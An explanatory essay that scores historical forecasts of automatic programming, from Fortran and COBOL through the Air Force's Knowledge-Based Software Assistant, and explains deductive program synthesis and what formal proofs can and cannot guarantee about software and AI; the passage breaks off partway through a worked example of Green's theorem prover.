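# Failed forecasts of automatic programming and what they imply for provable guarantees about AI

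## What is automatic programming, and what is a provable guarantee?

Automatic programming means having a machine produce a computer program from a description of what someone wants. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and some expected the machine to also prove mathematically that the program was correct. For decades the proof-based methods worked only on small programs. In the 2020s, large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text and code) automated much of programming without proofs.

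A provable guarantee is a proved statement that a system will not behave in a specified harmful way, given stated assumptions. The guarantee may rule out the harm entirely or only set an upper limit on its probability. Some researchers now forecast such guarantees for advanced AI, and the long record of forecasts about automatic programming is one of the few sources of evidence on how such forecasts turn out.

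### Sorting a list

A program is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, gives a program that puts a list of numbers in order using two short functions. The first inserts a number into a list that is already in order. It compares the number with the first one in the list, puts it in front if it is no larger, and otherwise moves to the next one and compares again. The second function sorts a whole list by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and inserting that number into the result.

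A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. The textbook's test uses the opening digits of pi. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, the program should return 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9, and it does. The program therefore works on that list, but there are infinitely many other lists that the test doesn't check.

Going further requires a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. For a sorting program, "puts the list in order" is not precise enough. Software Foundations defines a function *f* as a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list *l*, the output *f*(*l*) is sorted and is a permutation of *l*, meaning that it contains the same numbers the same number of times. The permutation requirement is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would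 qualify, because an empty list counts as sorted.

A proof covers every list at once. Suppose the program correctly sorts all lists of some length. Given a list one number longer, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest correctly by assumption, and then inserts the first number into the result. We therefore need to show that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps it sorted and neither loses nor duplicates anything. Both facts have short proofs. Since the program also handles the empty list correctly, it correctly sorts lists of length one, then two, and so on for every length.

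Testing and widespread use can miss bugs even in a standard sorting routine. TimSort is the default sorting method in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of devices that use it well into the billions. They tried to prove the Java version correct and failed because it had a bug that made it crash under certain conditions. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) gives those conditions, a repaired version, and a machine-checked proof that the repaired version is free of the bug. This is weaker than a proof that the repaired version sorts every list correctly.

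All of this has been program verification, in which someone tries to prove that an existing program is correct. In more demanding forms of automatic programming, the machine gets only the two-part specification and has to come up with insertion sort, or something better, on its own. It might use deductive synthesis, which derives the program from a mathematical proof that every list has a sorted permutation. It might instead use trial and error or imitate sorting programs that people have already written, but those methods don't ensure that the result is correct.

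Either way, much depends on the specification. Another edition of the same chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, warns students that they can prove a program meets its specification but cannot prove that they have the right specification. The textbook's remedy is to define "sorted" in two ways, by comparing neighbours and by comparing any two positions in the list, and to prove the definitions equivalent. This raises confidence in the specification but does not prove it right. Both definitions also leave out speed. A program that tried every possible order of the numbers until it found a sorted one would satisfy both, but would be far too slow to use on a list of fifty numbers.

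### What a checked proof rests on

People make mistakes in proofs too, so the proofs that matter here are formal ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that software has to do the checking. It helps to distinguish theorem provers from proof assistants, although Hales and many others use the terms interchangeably. A theorem prover searches for a proof by itself. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (until recently called Coq), checks every step of a proof that a person or an AI has written.

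Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and proof assistants make use of this difference. A small core program, the kernel, checks each proof regardless of where it came from. According to MIT lecture notes on Lean, an AI's search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, as long as the kernel accepts the result. This has let AI systems take over very large proof projects. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

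Everything that must be right for a proof accepted by the kernel to mean what it seems to mean is usually called the trusted base. It includes the checker itself. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel and got past a week-old version of an independent checker because of a second, unrelated bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. By October Lean came with four additional checkers. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and, under heavy human supervision, proved it consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs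 may remain in the compiler and runtime that turn the checker into a working program.

Still, a faulty checker is probably a lesser worry than a statement that doesn't mean what its readers think, which a checker cannot detect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It is false because the theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement as long as the checker is sound. A true statement that is weaker than its readers suppose can do more damage. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code in around 38 of these does not state the paper's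 main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

Software has the same kind of problem. De Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) present a compression program that a general-purpose AI translated into Lean and proved correct. The theorem is that compressing any data under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is valuable to know, but it does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller. A pair of programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy an equation of the same form. A more extreme case is the vacuous proof, a valid proof of a statement with little or no bearing on the behaviour people care about. An example would be a proof that the list-discarding program from earlier always returns a sorted list.

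The trusted base grows again when the theorem concerns software on a physical machine. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and its developers have proved that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be correct for the proof to hold, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one family of processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and devices that write directly to memory. The hardware must also work to specification and be free of tampering. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The developers regard such a list as a strength, because a reviewer can check a handful of explicit assumptions far more easily than many thousands of lines of code. They add that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world",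 and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions first.

### A name that kept moving

In the early 1950s, people used the term "automatic programming" for software that nobody would describe that way today. Programmers then wrote numerical instructions for a particular machine. Backus (1978) recalled that some "automatic programming" systems mainly let programmers refer to memory locations by symbols and write numbers in decimal. Most of the larger systems imitated a computer that was easier to program than the real one.

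John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, the best known of the early compilers. A compiler translates a language that people find convenient, which in Fortran's case is close to algebra, into machine instructions. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) described the hope that the IBM 704 computer might "code problems for itself" and produce programs as good as those of human coders, "but without the errors". A year later, Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that Fortran was thought to be producing over half of the instructions written for some sixty 704 installations. One Fortran statement yielded about seven machine instructions on average, and the programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. According to one contractor's records, each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much as before.

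After that success, the term soon took on a new meaning. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, call automatic programming a "moving target" and remark that the term had been quite appropriate for assemblers (which turn short symbolic codes into machine instructions) and compilers when those were new. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automatic programming* describes the same change, from translating an algorithm into machine code to finding the algorithm. A Fortran programmer who wanted a sorted list had to supply the method step by step, whereas under the later meaning a description of the problem was supposed to be enough.

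By the time Rich and Waters wrote, people expected even more of automatic programming. In what Rich and Waters call the "cocktail party" description, an end user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a system that knows nothing about the user's field turns it into an efficient program. Such a system would serve end users directly, work in any domain and need no human help. Rich and Waters thought this combination was probably unachievable, and observed that every line of research gave up one of the three features to get the other two.

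This makes it easy to score a forecast wrongly. If each success is dropped from the definition, "automatic programming" comes to mean whatever machines cannot yet do, and the record will contain only failures. If the definition is too loose, almost any new tool will make almost any old forecast come true. The fair way is to judge forecasters by what they meant when they wrote, including how much they expected a person to spell out, how wide a range of programs they had in mind, how much help they allowed along the way, and whether they promised a proof.

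Even a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong on these terms. The 704 did come to produce code about as good as a human coder's, as Backus and colleagues had hoped, but not "without the errors." Fortran's translator removed one class of mistakes by listing statements that broke the rules of the language. If a programmer typed the wrong formula in correct Fortran, the translator still produced code for that formula.

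### Three predictions

Forecasts in this area often conflate three predictions that can come true or fail separately. The first is that machines will write programs, and the second is that machines will prove that programs meet their specifications. The third and most ambitious is that proofs will guarantee that a system acting in the world does no harm.

A machine might write good software for an insulin pump without anyone proving anything about it. The evidence for the software's quality would then come from tests and experience. A machine might also prove that the program never commands more than a set dose in any hour. This result would be a theorem about a program and a specification, and a proof assistant can check whether the proof is valid.

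The patient, however, wants to avoid harm. Proving anything about that requires a definition of harm and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here the model would have to cover how commands move the pump, how insulin changes blood sugar, how far the sensor can err, and what the patient might eat or do. Much of this is uncertain, so the theorem would probably bound the chance of a dangerous episode rather than rule one out. It would also hold only for patients who fit the model, and someone would have to take measurements to find out whether a given patient does.

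Success with one of these predictions is therefore limited evidence about the others. Language models learned to write programs without proving them correct, while the seL4 team proved a great deal about a kernel that people had written by hand. The predictions are still partly related. An AI that writes programs well may also write proofs well, as the compression example suggests, and a guarantee about a pump's effect on a patient would normally need a proof about the pump's software. But that guarantee would also need a world model and a definition of harm, which have no counterpart in the sorting example, where the specification takes one line and the world consists of lists.

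## Who promised automatic programming, and by when?

Predictions that machines would take over writing programs are about as old as compilers. They came from researchers describing what they hoped to build, governments that paid for the research, companies with a product to sell, and newspapers. Only a few had a deadline. Those are much easier to score, because a defender of the others can always say that they have yet to come true.

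### Languages that would do the coding

Backus and his colleagues at IBM made their boldest claim about Fortran in a preliminary report of 1954, before the system existed. They wrote that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and let people solve problems for less than half the usual cost. Fortran took over much of the hand coding, and the contractor's records support the cost forecast, but programmers still have to debug their code.

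The committee that met in 1959 and 1960 to design COBOL, a language for business programs, "agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program", according to Gorelik (2026) in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. It wanted the language to use as much English as possible and suit inexperienced programmers, even if that made it less powerful. A line of COBOL might read "MOVE amount TO total". Others went further, hoping that if programs looked like English, managers might read or even write them and could hire cheaper staff. A book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) adds that people expected the same languages to help skilled programmers deliver difficult systems on time. The reviewer calls these expectations inconsistent and concludes that the languages did not meet them. Many more people did learn to program, as the committee had wanted.

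Demand for programmers grew anyway. According to Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, the United States had about 5,400 computers in 1960 and more than 74,000 in 1970. In 1969, American firms spent $7 billion on computers and related equipment and another $14 billion on computer staff and materials. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the early programmers, cites a March 1967 *Fortune* article headlined "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers". By the end of the decade people spoke of a "software crisis", because large projects had a reputation for running late, going over budget and being full of bugs. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled the earlier "naive expectation" that more powerful machines would end the difficulty of programming. In practice, more powerful machines let people attempt much larger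 programs.

Forecasts that programming would get easier came true several times in this period, but forecasts that the world would need fewer programmers did not. One likely reason the need did not fall is that cheaper programming made more programs worth writing.

### Simon's deadlines

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics, was more willing than most to name a year. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the speech and notes that a computer first beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. None of the speech's four predictions was about programming, but much of Simon and Newell's confidence came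 from their own program for finding proofs of theorems, an ability that deductive synthesis would later need.

In 1960 Simon contributed an essay to a book about what companies would look like in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes it at length. Simon expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would have the technical capability to perform "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving abilities sooner, and wrote that it would be surprising if this took more than a decade. He thought replacing eyes, hands and legs would be harder. Writing programs is one of these functions, so his forecast implied automatic programming well before 1985, and it failed. In 2002 Langlois thought that whether computers had duplicated human problem-solving depended on what one counts.

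Simon was more careful about what would happen to jobs. He pointed out that we can't tell whether anyone will use a machine for a task just from knowing that it can do the task. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Companies will then use their computers for arithmetic, and the proportion of stenographers among their employees will rise even though a computer could do that job too. Langlois thinks this part of the essay has held up remarkably well.

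Simon's best-known remark on programmers is about their extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes it in a 2025 passage that appears on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison. According to Ng, Simon wrote in the 1960s that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful", and added: "More and more, computers will program themselves." Ng treats this as an early example of bad career advice. Simon probably did expect programmers to become scarce, but his sentence about extinction only compares the likelihood of two outcomes and gives no date for either. It is a much weaker claim than the one about 1985, which is a better example of a failed forecast.

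The number of programmers in the US did fall, several decades after Simon wrote, but the number of software developers rose by more. Gorelik gives US labour statistics that separate "computer programmers", who write code to someone else's design, from "software developers", who also work out what to build. Each group had about 700,000 members in 2000. By 2019 there were only 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The official count of programmers for 2024 was 121,200, although a change in classification after 2019 makes the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones.

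### Research goals, products and headlines

Researchers who worked on automatic programming tended to describe a goal without giving a date. In 1969 Cordell Green, then at Stanford Research Institute (later SRI International), used a theorem prover to derive small programs from statements of what they should do. This showed that the idea could work, but it didn't commit anyone to a schedule. Robert Balzer's *A Global View of Automatic Programming* (1973) went further. It described one approach in which a user would explain the task and its subject matter in natural language, using the ordinary terms of the field, and the system would supply all the necessary knowledge of computing. This is close to the "cocktail party" description that Rich and Waters later called probably unachievable. No general system of this kind appeared before the language models of the 2020s.

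People with something to sell made bolder promises. In 1981 the consultant James Martin published a book called *Application Development Without Programmers*. Martin argued that computers were multiplying faster than people who could program them, so users would have to build more applications themselves. The tools for doing so became known as fourth-generation languages. In the same year a small British company released The Last One, which generated a BASIC program from the user's menu choices. Its creator said it would be the last program a human needed to write.

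The Last One was obviously not the last program anyone had to write. Martin's case is harder to judge. Gorelik credits the fourth-generation wave with spreadsheets, report builders and SQL (a language for querying databases). All of these let people do things that once required a programmer. If a budget in a spreadsheet counts as an application, people without programmers developed applications on an enormous scale. But Martin's title was wrong if it means that companies could do without programmers altogether, because demand for them rose throughout the decade.

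Newspapers tended to drop such distinctions. In September 1987 the Israeli daily *Maariv* ran an article under a headline that Gorelik translates as "programming, a profession with no future". The specialist it quoted, Ezra Ben-Kochav, had claimed only that programming was a shrinking component of computer systems and that the new tools halved a project's development time. Unlike his claim about development time, the headline is too vague to check, and the profession grew for decades afterwards.

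Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, planning to spend roughly ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, over ten years. It aimed to build computers that reasoned in logic and conversed in something close to natural language. The project relied on logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the machine searches for an answer that follows from them. In principle, the programmer then doesn't have to spell out each step. According to Gorelik, ordinary computers from Sun and Intel overtook the project's specialised machines before the ten years were up, and people now generally regard the project as a commercial failure. That failure is weaker evidence against automatic programming than against specialised hardware, since a better idea running on ordinary computers could have survived the competition.

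### Two sceptics

David Parnas and Fred Brooks made the best-known arguments against these forecasts in the mid-1980s. Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He explained his resignation in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), including one on whether automatic programming could produce the shield's software.

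Parnas began by recalling that Saul Gorn had asked in the 1940s whether automatic programming was feasible and had answered yes, but Gorn meant what later programmers would call an assembler. Ever since, Parnas argued, the phrase had been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones people already had. Better languages are useful, but their users usually still have to describe how to solve the problem, not just the problem itself. For missile defence, automatic programming would be no help, because nobody knew enough about a future attack to write the trustworthy specification it would need.

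The history of the term "automatic programming" settles very little. If the term just means programming in a higher-level language, then even a machine that wrote whole applications from plain English would only make English the next such language. The objection about specifications is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how the term is defined.

Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single advance in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided programming into an essential part, deciding exactly what the software should be and do, and an accidental part, expressing those decisions in a form that a machine can run. If the accidental part takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that eliminated it would multiply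 productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). When *a* is one half, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that high after thirty years of better languages.

Brooks allowed for exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts know good rules for choosing a method. The arithmetic also assumes that the new tool does not change the essential part of the work, so it would not apply to a machine that could help decide what to build. Brooks reaffirmed the forecast in 1995, and no such machine had arrived by 1996.

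By then the US Air Force was well into the Knowledge-Based Software Assistant, the most carefully scheduled attempt of the period. In *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*, Green, Luckham and colleagues (1983) had set short-, middle- and long-term goals for it, with a range of years for each. Few of the other forecasts were nearly as specific.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
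|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | IBM's Fortran team (researchers) | Fortran will virtually eliminate coding and debugging and more than halve costs | None | Right about much of the hand coding and probably about cost, wrong about debugging |
| 1959–60 | COBOL committee | More people will be able to program | None | Came true, but managers did not replace programmers |
| 1960 | Simon (researcher) | Machines will be able to perform every human function in organizations | Well before 1985 | Missed |
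| 1960s | Simon | Programmers are likelier to die out than to become all-powerful | None | The occupation grew for decades; the narrow job of coding to a given design later shrank |
| 1973 | Balzer (researcher) | Users will describe tasks in natural language and the system will supply the computing knowledge | None | No general system before the 2020s |
| 1981 | Martin (consultant) | Users will develop applications without programmers | None | True of spreadsheets and simple queries, false of most large software |
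| 1981 | Makers of The Last One (vendor) | No human will need to write another program | Immediate | Wrong |
| 1982 | Japan's trade ministry (sponsor) | Computers will reason in logic and converse in near-natural language | 1992 | Commercial failure |
| 1983 | Green and colleagues (researchers, for the US Air Force) | An assistant will let developers maintain very large programs by editing specifications | Stages from 1986 to 1998 | Prototypes of most parts, on small problems |
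| 1985 | Parnas (sceptic) | Automatic programming will not solve the software problem of missile defence | None | No system of the period showed otherwise |
| 1986 | Brooks (sceptic) | No single development will bring a tenfold gain | 1996 | Held |
| 1987 | *Maariv* (newspaper) | Programming has no future | None | Wrong for decades |

### The Air Force's fifteen-year plan

The plan came out of a year-long study that the Air Force commissioned from the Kestrel Institute in California. Its five authors included Cordell Green, Balzer, and Charles Rich of Rich and Waters, so they knew the field's earlier hopes firsthand. They began by complaining that hardware had become about a thousand times better over the previous 15 to 20 years, while new languages and management methods had raised programmers' productivity far less than tenfold. They cited an estimate that doubling productivity would save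 the Defense Department $2.5 to $3 billion a year.

Green and colleagues blamed the way people maintained software. Suppose a program has to list aircraft in the order they need inspection. The specification is one sentence, but programmers who want speed will implement it across many parts of the code, and they seldom write down why. When the inspection rule changes, someone has to find and patch all those places. In the proposed system, a developer would start from a formal specification and choose a series of transformations, each bringing it closer to an efficient program. The machine would apply and record them. To change the program later, the developer would edit the specification and have the machine replay the recorded steps, adjusting any that no longer fitted. If each transformation preserved correctness, the process would produce the program and a proof of its correctness together.

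They had in mind programs of more than a million instructions, the kind that occupied over a hundred programmers for several years. They did not promise full automation, and they explicitly excluded both generating production-quality code automatically from a formal specification and translating ordinary English into formal specifications. They kept a person involved because they believed experts with a machine's help would always be able to work from more abstract specifications than a fully automatic system could handle. Balzer had hoped for natural language ten years earlier, so expectations had already fallen.

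The short-term goals were due in three to five years, between 1986 and 1988. Green and colleagues planned separate prototypes, which they called facets, for activities such as project management, requirements, specification, development, performance, testing and documentation, along with a common framework to hold them together. The middle stage, due by 1993, would add automated development and automated replay and join many of the facets into one system. They called this integration the watershed test of the whole idea. In the long term, ten to fifteen years out, a prototype would combine all the facets, and engineers would turn at least one such prototype into a product for real use.

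Nine years later, the research company MITRE reviewed the programme for the Air Force. In *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, Chase and Reubenstein (1992) found prototypes of most facets. Nobody had received a contract for testing or documentation, although the short-term goals for these were only to help maintain test cases and put documents online. Budget cuts had ended the first project-management effort early. The common framework had made little difference to the other teams, and the reviewers thought it had come too soon, before anyone understood what the facets would need. Meanwhile, the main teams had developed their own specification languages.

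The facet closest to automatic programming was among the most successful. Users of a system called KIDS picked a design tactic, such as divide and conquer, from a menu. KIDS then applied the tactic to the specification and proved whatever properties the step required. It met its short-term goals for combinatorial algorithms, which search through arrangements of things, and had begun the middle stage with a limited form of replay. But Chase and Reubenstein noted that the problems it solved were still relatively small. It did not yet handle concurrency, interrupts, error handling or security, all of which matter a great deal in military software.

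They were also cautious about the central promise of maintaining software by editing its specification. They called it "a beautiful idea in theory", but said the route from specification to code was "far from automated". They still expected dramatic gains in productivity, but no longer astounding ones. The programme's clearest success was unplanned. A company called Reasoning Systems took Refine, a specification language from the project, and found a market for it in reverse engineering, which means analysing existing code to work out what it does. The Air Force's own prototypes could not do reverse engineering.

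Chase and Reubenstein wrote that funding constraints had apparently narrowed the second phase, and a better-funded programme might have got further. But even the funded facets had not yet been shown to handle large programs.

The programme then ran a controlled experiment, which was unusual for this field. *Empirical Evaluation of KBSA Technology* (Sasso, 1997) reports on trials that Andersen Consulting carried out in 1994 with a demonstration system its own staff had built. The experimenters made two versions, one with the assistant's advanced commands and one with only what the leading commercial design tools of the time offered. Each participant did equivalent tasks with both versions, so that differences in skill would not distort the comparison. The basic version came first in one pair of sessions and the advanced version came first in the other, to cancel out the effect of practice.

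Five groups took part, each for two days. The experimenters discarded the performance data from two pilot groups and kept those from the Naval Postgraduate School, Andersen Consulting and the University of Cincinnati. A typical exercise had about twenty tasks, all edits to a formal specification through diagrams and menus, such as turning a property of an object into a link between two objects. The advanced version was faster in 96 of 99 paired comparisons (the counts for the three sites add up to only 94). On average, a task took about two and a half times as long without the advanced commands. In the summary, Sasso reports an improvement of up to 2.7 times, which matches the average for the best group. The completeness of the finished specifications also rose, from 85% to 98% at the Naval Postgraduate School and from 83% to 94% at Andersen.

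The gain mostly disappeared over a whole exercise. Average completion time fell by about 20% in the Andersen group and 10% in the naval one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight people gave usable data, and one of them took considerably longer with the advanced version. Presumably the commands that saved so much time made up only part of the work. Brooks's arithmetic applies here, since speeding up one part of a job saves little overall if the rest takes most of the time.

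Other features of the experiment also limit what can be concluded from the 2.7. Sasso acknowledges that the experimenters could choose tasks to suit the commands they already had, which real projects could not do. The participants had no time to learn the formal specification language, generated no production code, and made little use of the recorded development history on which replay depended. The experiment therefore left the main idea of 1983 untested. Sasso argues that the results may understate the benefits, because the basic version was strong and the untested features might have added more. This is possible, but the experiment can't show whether it is true.

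Companies that used related tools reported more impressive results, but under less controlled conditions. Motorola used specifications to generate programs of 2,000 to 3,000 lines for communications devices, and reported that coding time fell by a factor of 3.6. Boeing used Refine's descendants to rework COBOL systems of up to 750,000 lines, but this was reverse engineering, which the original plan had not included. The largest reported gain, a factor of five from a design tool at Andersen Consulting itself, was still less than a factor of ten.

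In 1997, fourteen years into the plan, Sasso still expected the programme's more advanced prototype to be ready for field trials "within the next year". Green and colleagues had hoped that by about then engineers would have turned such a prototype into a product and delivered it to users.

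## How was a program to be extracted from a proof?

The hope that a machine could produce a program together with a proof of its correctness was older than the Air Force plan. Cordell Green, who co-wrote the plan, and Richard Waldinger had both worked on the idea in the late 1960s. Waldinger went on to develop it at SRI with Zohar Manna of Stanford University. Their method, deductive synthesis, turns a specification into a theorem that a suitable output exists for every permitted input. A proof of the right kind contains a way of computing that output, which becomes the program.

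### Proofs that contain programs

The theorem has the form "for every input *x* satisfying *P*(*x*), there is an output *z* satisfying *R*(*x*, *z*)", where *P* is the condition on inputs and *R* is the required relation between input and output. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) gives the integer square root as an example. There *P*(*x*) requires *x* to be a non-negative integer, and *R*(*x*, *z*) requires *z* to be an integer with *z*² ≤ *x* < (*z* + 1)². For 30 the output is 5, because 25 ≤ 30 < 36, but neither condition contains a method for finding *z*.

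Some valid proofs don't contain a method for finding what they prove exists. A well-known example shows that an irrational number, one that no fraction equals exactly, can give a rational result when raised to an irrational power. Take √2 to the power √2. If the result is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 to the power 2, which is exactly 2, and that is an example. The proof leaves open which case holds, so it doesn't identify a specific pair of numbers. A program that followed it would have to test whether √2 to the power √2 is rational, and the proof provides no such test.

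Deductive synthesis therefore needs constructive proofs, which must indicate a computational method for finding the output (Manna and Waldinger, *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, 1992). In practice, this mostly means that a proof cannot assert that something exists without constructing it, and cannot split into cases unless a program can test which case holds.

### The larger of two numbers

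Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*. The output *z* must satisfy *z* ≥ *a* and *z* ≥ *b*. It must also equal *a* or *b*, since otherwise a program could return 100 when given 3 and 5.

To prove that such a *z* always exists, first suppose that *a* ≥ *b*, and choose *z* = *a*. Then *z* ≥ *a* because every number is at least as large as itself, *z* ≥ *b* by supposition, and *z* equals *a* by choice. If *a* ≥ *b* is false, then *b* is larger, and choosing *z* = *b* works for the same reasons. The proof is constructive, because it names *z* in both cases and a computer can test whether *a* ≥ *b*. The program is:

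if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b*

The case split has become an if-then-else, and the number chosen in each case has become the result of that branch.

A machine needs some bookkeeping to do this. Manna and Waldinger put the goals in a table with an extra column for the output. Each row means that if the goal is true, the output beside it meets the specification. In their notation, slightly simplified, the proof looks like this:

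| Step | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the specification | *z* ≥ *a* and *z* ≥ *b* and (*z* = *a* or *z* = *b*) | *z* |
| 2. Put *a* for *z* in step 1 and simplify | *a* ≥ *b* | *a* |
| 3. Put *b* for *z* in step 1 and simplify | *b* ≥ *a* | *b* |
| 4. Replace the goal of step 3 with one that implies it | not (*a* ≥ *b*) | *b* |
| 5. Combine steps 2 and 4 | true | if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b* |

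The last step works because either *a* ≥ *b* or its negation must hold, so nothing remains to prove. But the two goals have different outputs, so the program has to choose between them. Manna and Waldinger use the same step to derive a program that finds the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest.

### Division by induction

The program above makes one comparison and stops. Most useful programs have to repeat some step a number of times that depends on the input. In deductive synthesis, the repetition comes from mathematical induction, the kind of argument used earlier to show that insertion sort works on lists of every length.

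Manna and Waldinger's main example is division. Given an integer *i* ≥ 0 and an integer *j* > 0, the program should find the quotient *y*, such that for some remainder *z*:

*i* = *y* · *j* + *z* and 0 ≤ *z* < *j*

For 17 and 5 the quotient is 3 and the remainder 2, because 17 = 3 · 5 + 2.

We first try *y* = 0. The equation becomes *i* = *z*, so the remainder must be *i*. We already know that *i* ≥ 0, so only *i* < *j* is left to prove. The output 0 is therefore correct whenever *i* < *j*.

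If the quotient isn't 0, it is one more than some other number, so write *y* = *y*₁ + 1. The equation becomes *i* = *y*₁ · *j* + *j* + *z*, and subtracting *j* from both sides gives:

*i* − *j* = *y*₁ · *j* + *z* and 0 ≤ *z* < *j*

This is the original problem with *i* − *j* in place of *i*. Induction allows us to assume that the program we are building, called div, already works for all smaller inputs. We can therefore take *y*₁ to be div(*i* − *j*, *j*), provided that *i* − *j* is a permitted input and is smaller than *i*. It is permitted when *j* ≤ *i*, and it is smaller because *j* is positive. So whenever *j* ≤ *i*, the output div(*i* − *j*, *j*) + 1 is correct. Since either *i* < *j* or *j* ≤ *i*, combining the two results as before completes the program:

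div(*i*, *j*) = if *i* < *j* then 0 else div(*i* − *j*, *j*) + 1

Given 17 and 5, the program calls itself on 12, then 7, then 2, where it returns 0. Adding 1 for each of the three calls gives 3.

The definition of div can use div itself because the inputs shrink with every call, and repeatedly subtracting a positive integer from *i* must eventually give a number below zero. If *j* were 0, *i* − *j* would be no smaller than *i*, the induction would fail, and the program would never stop. The input condition rules out *j* = 0, so the proof establishes both that the program finishes and that its answer is right.

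The same proof also yields a program for the remainder. The only change is to record *z* in the output column instead of *y*:

rem(*i*, *j*) = if *i* < *j* then *i* else rem(*i* − *j*, *j*)

Both programs are correct but slow. Dividing a billion by 2 takes 500 million subtractions. A proof by a different induction gives a much faster program. Suppose the proof first divides *i* by 2*j*, giving a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. If *r* < *j*, the quotient of *i* by *j* is 2*q*, and otherwise it is 2*q* + 1. A program that follows this proof doubles the divisor at each call and needs about 30 calls for the same division. In their 1971 paper *Toward automatic program synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger had examined how the choice of induction shapes the program. The paper outlines the method and gives recursive programs and loops for numbers, lists and trees.

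Sorting is similar. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, in *Everything you know is wrong*, describes a simple proof that every list has a sorted version: swap the smallest number to the front, then sort the rest of the list. The program extracted from this proof is selection sort, which takes about four times as long when the list is twice as long. Whoever chooses the proof also chooses the algorithm, even if unintentionally.

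### Making a theorem prover give answers

People worked out these derivations, but Green wanted software to do it. He already had a theorem prover, QA3, which he had built to answer questions. QA3 used resolution, a method of proof by contradiction that John Alan Robinson had published in 1965. To prove a statement, QA3 assumed the statement was false and combined this assumption with known facts until it reached a contradiction.

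If we assume that no suitable *z* exists and reach a contradiction, we know that one exists but not what it is. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, solved this problem by adding an extra term, which he called an answer literal, that records what the prover substitutes for *z*.

One of his examples is a robot that has to move an object to point *d*. The object starts at *b*. The robot can push it from *b* to *c*, and from *c* to *d*. QA3 has to prove that some state of the world exists in which the object is at *d*, so it starts from the denial of this and adds the answer literal. In words, the proof runs:

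1. Either the object is not at *d* in state *s*, or *s* is an answer.
2. Either the object is not at *c* in state *s*, or the answer is to push it from *c* to *d*.
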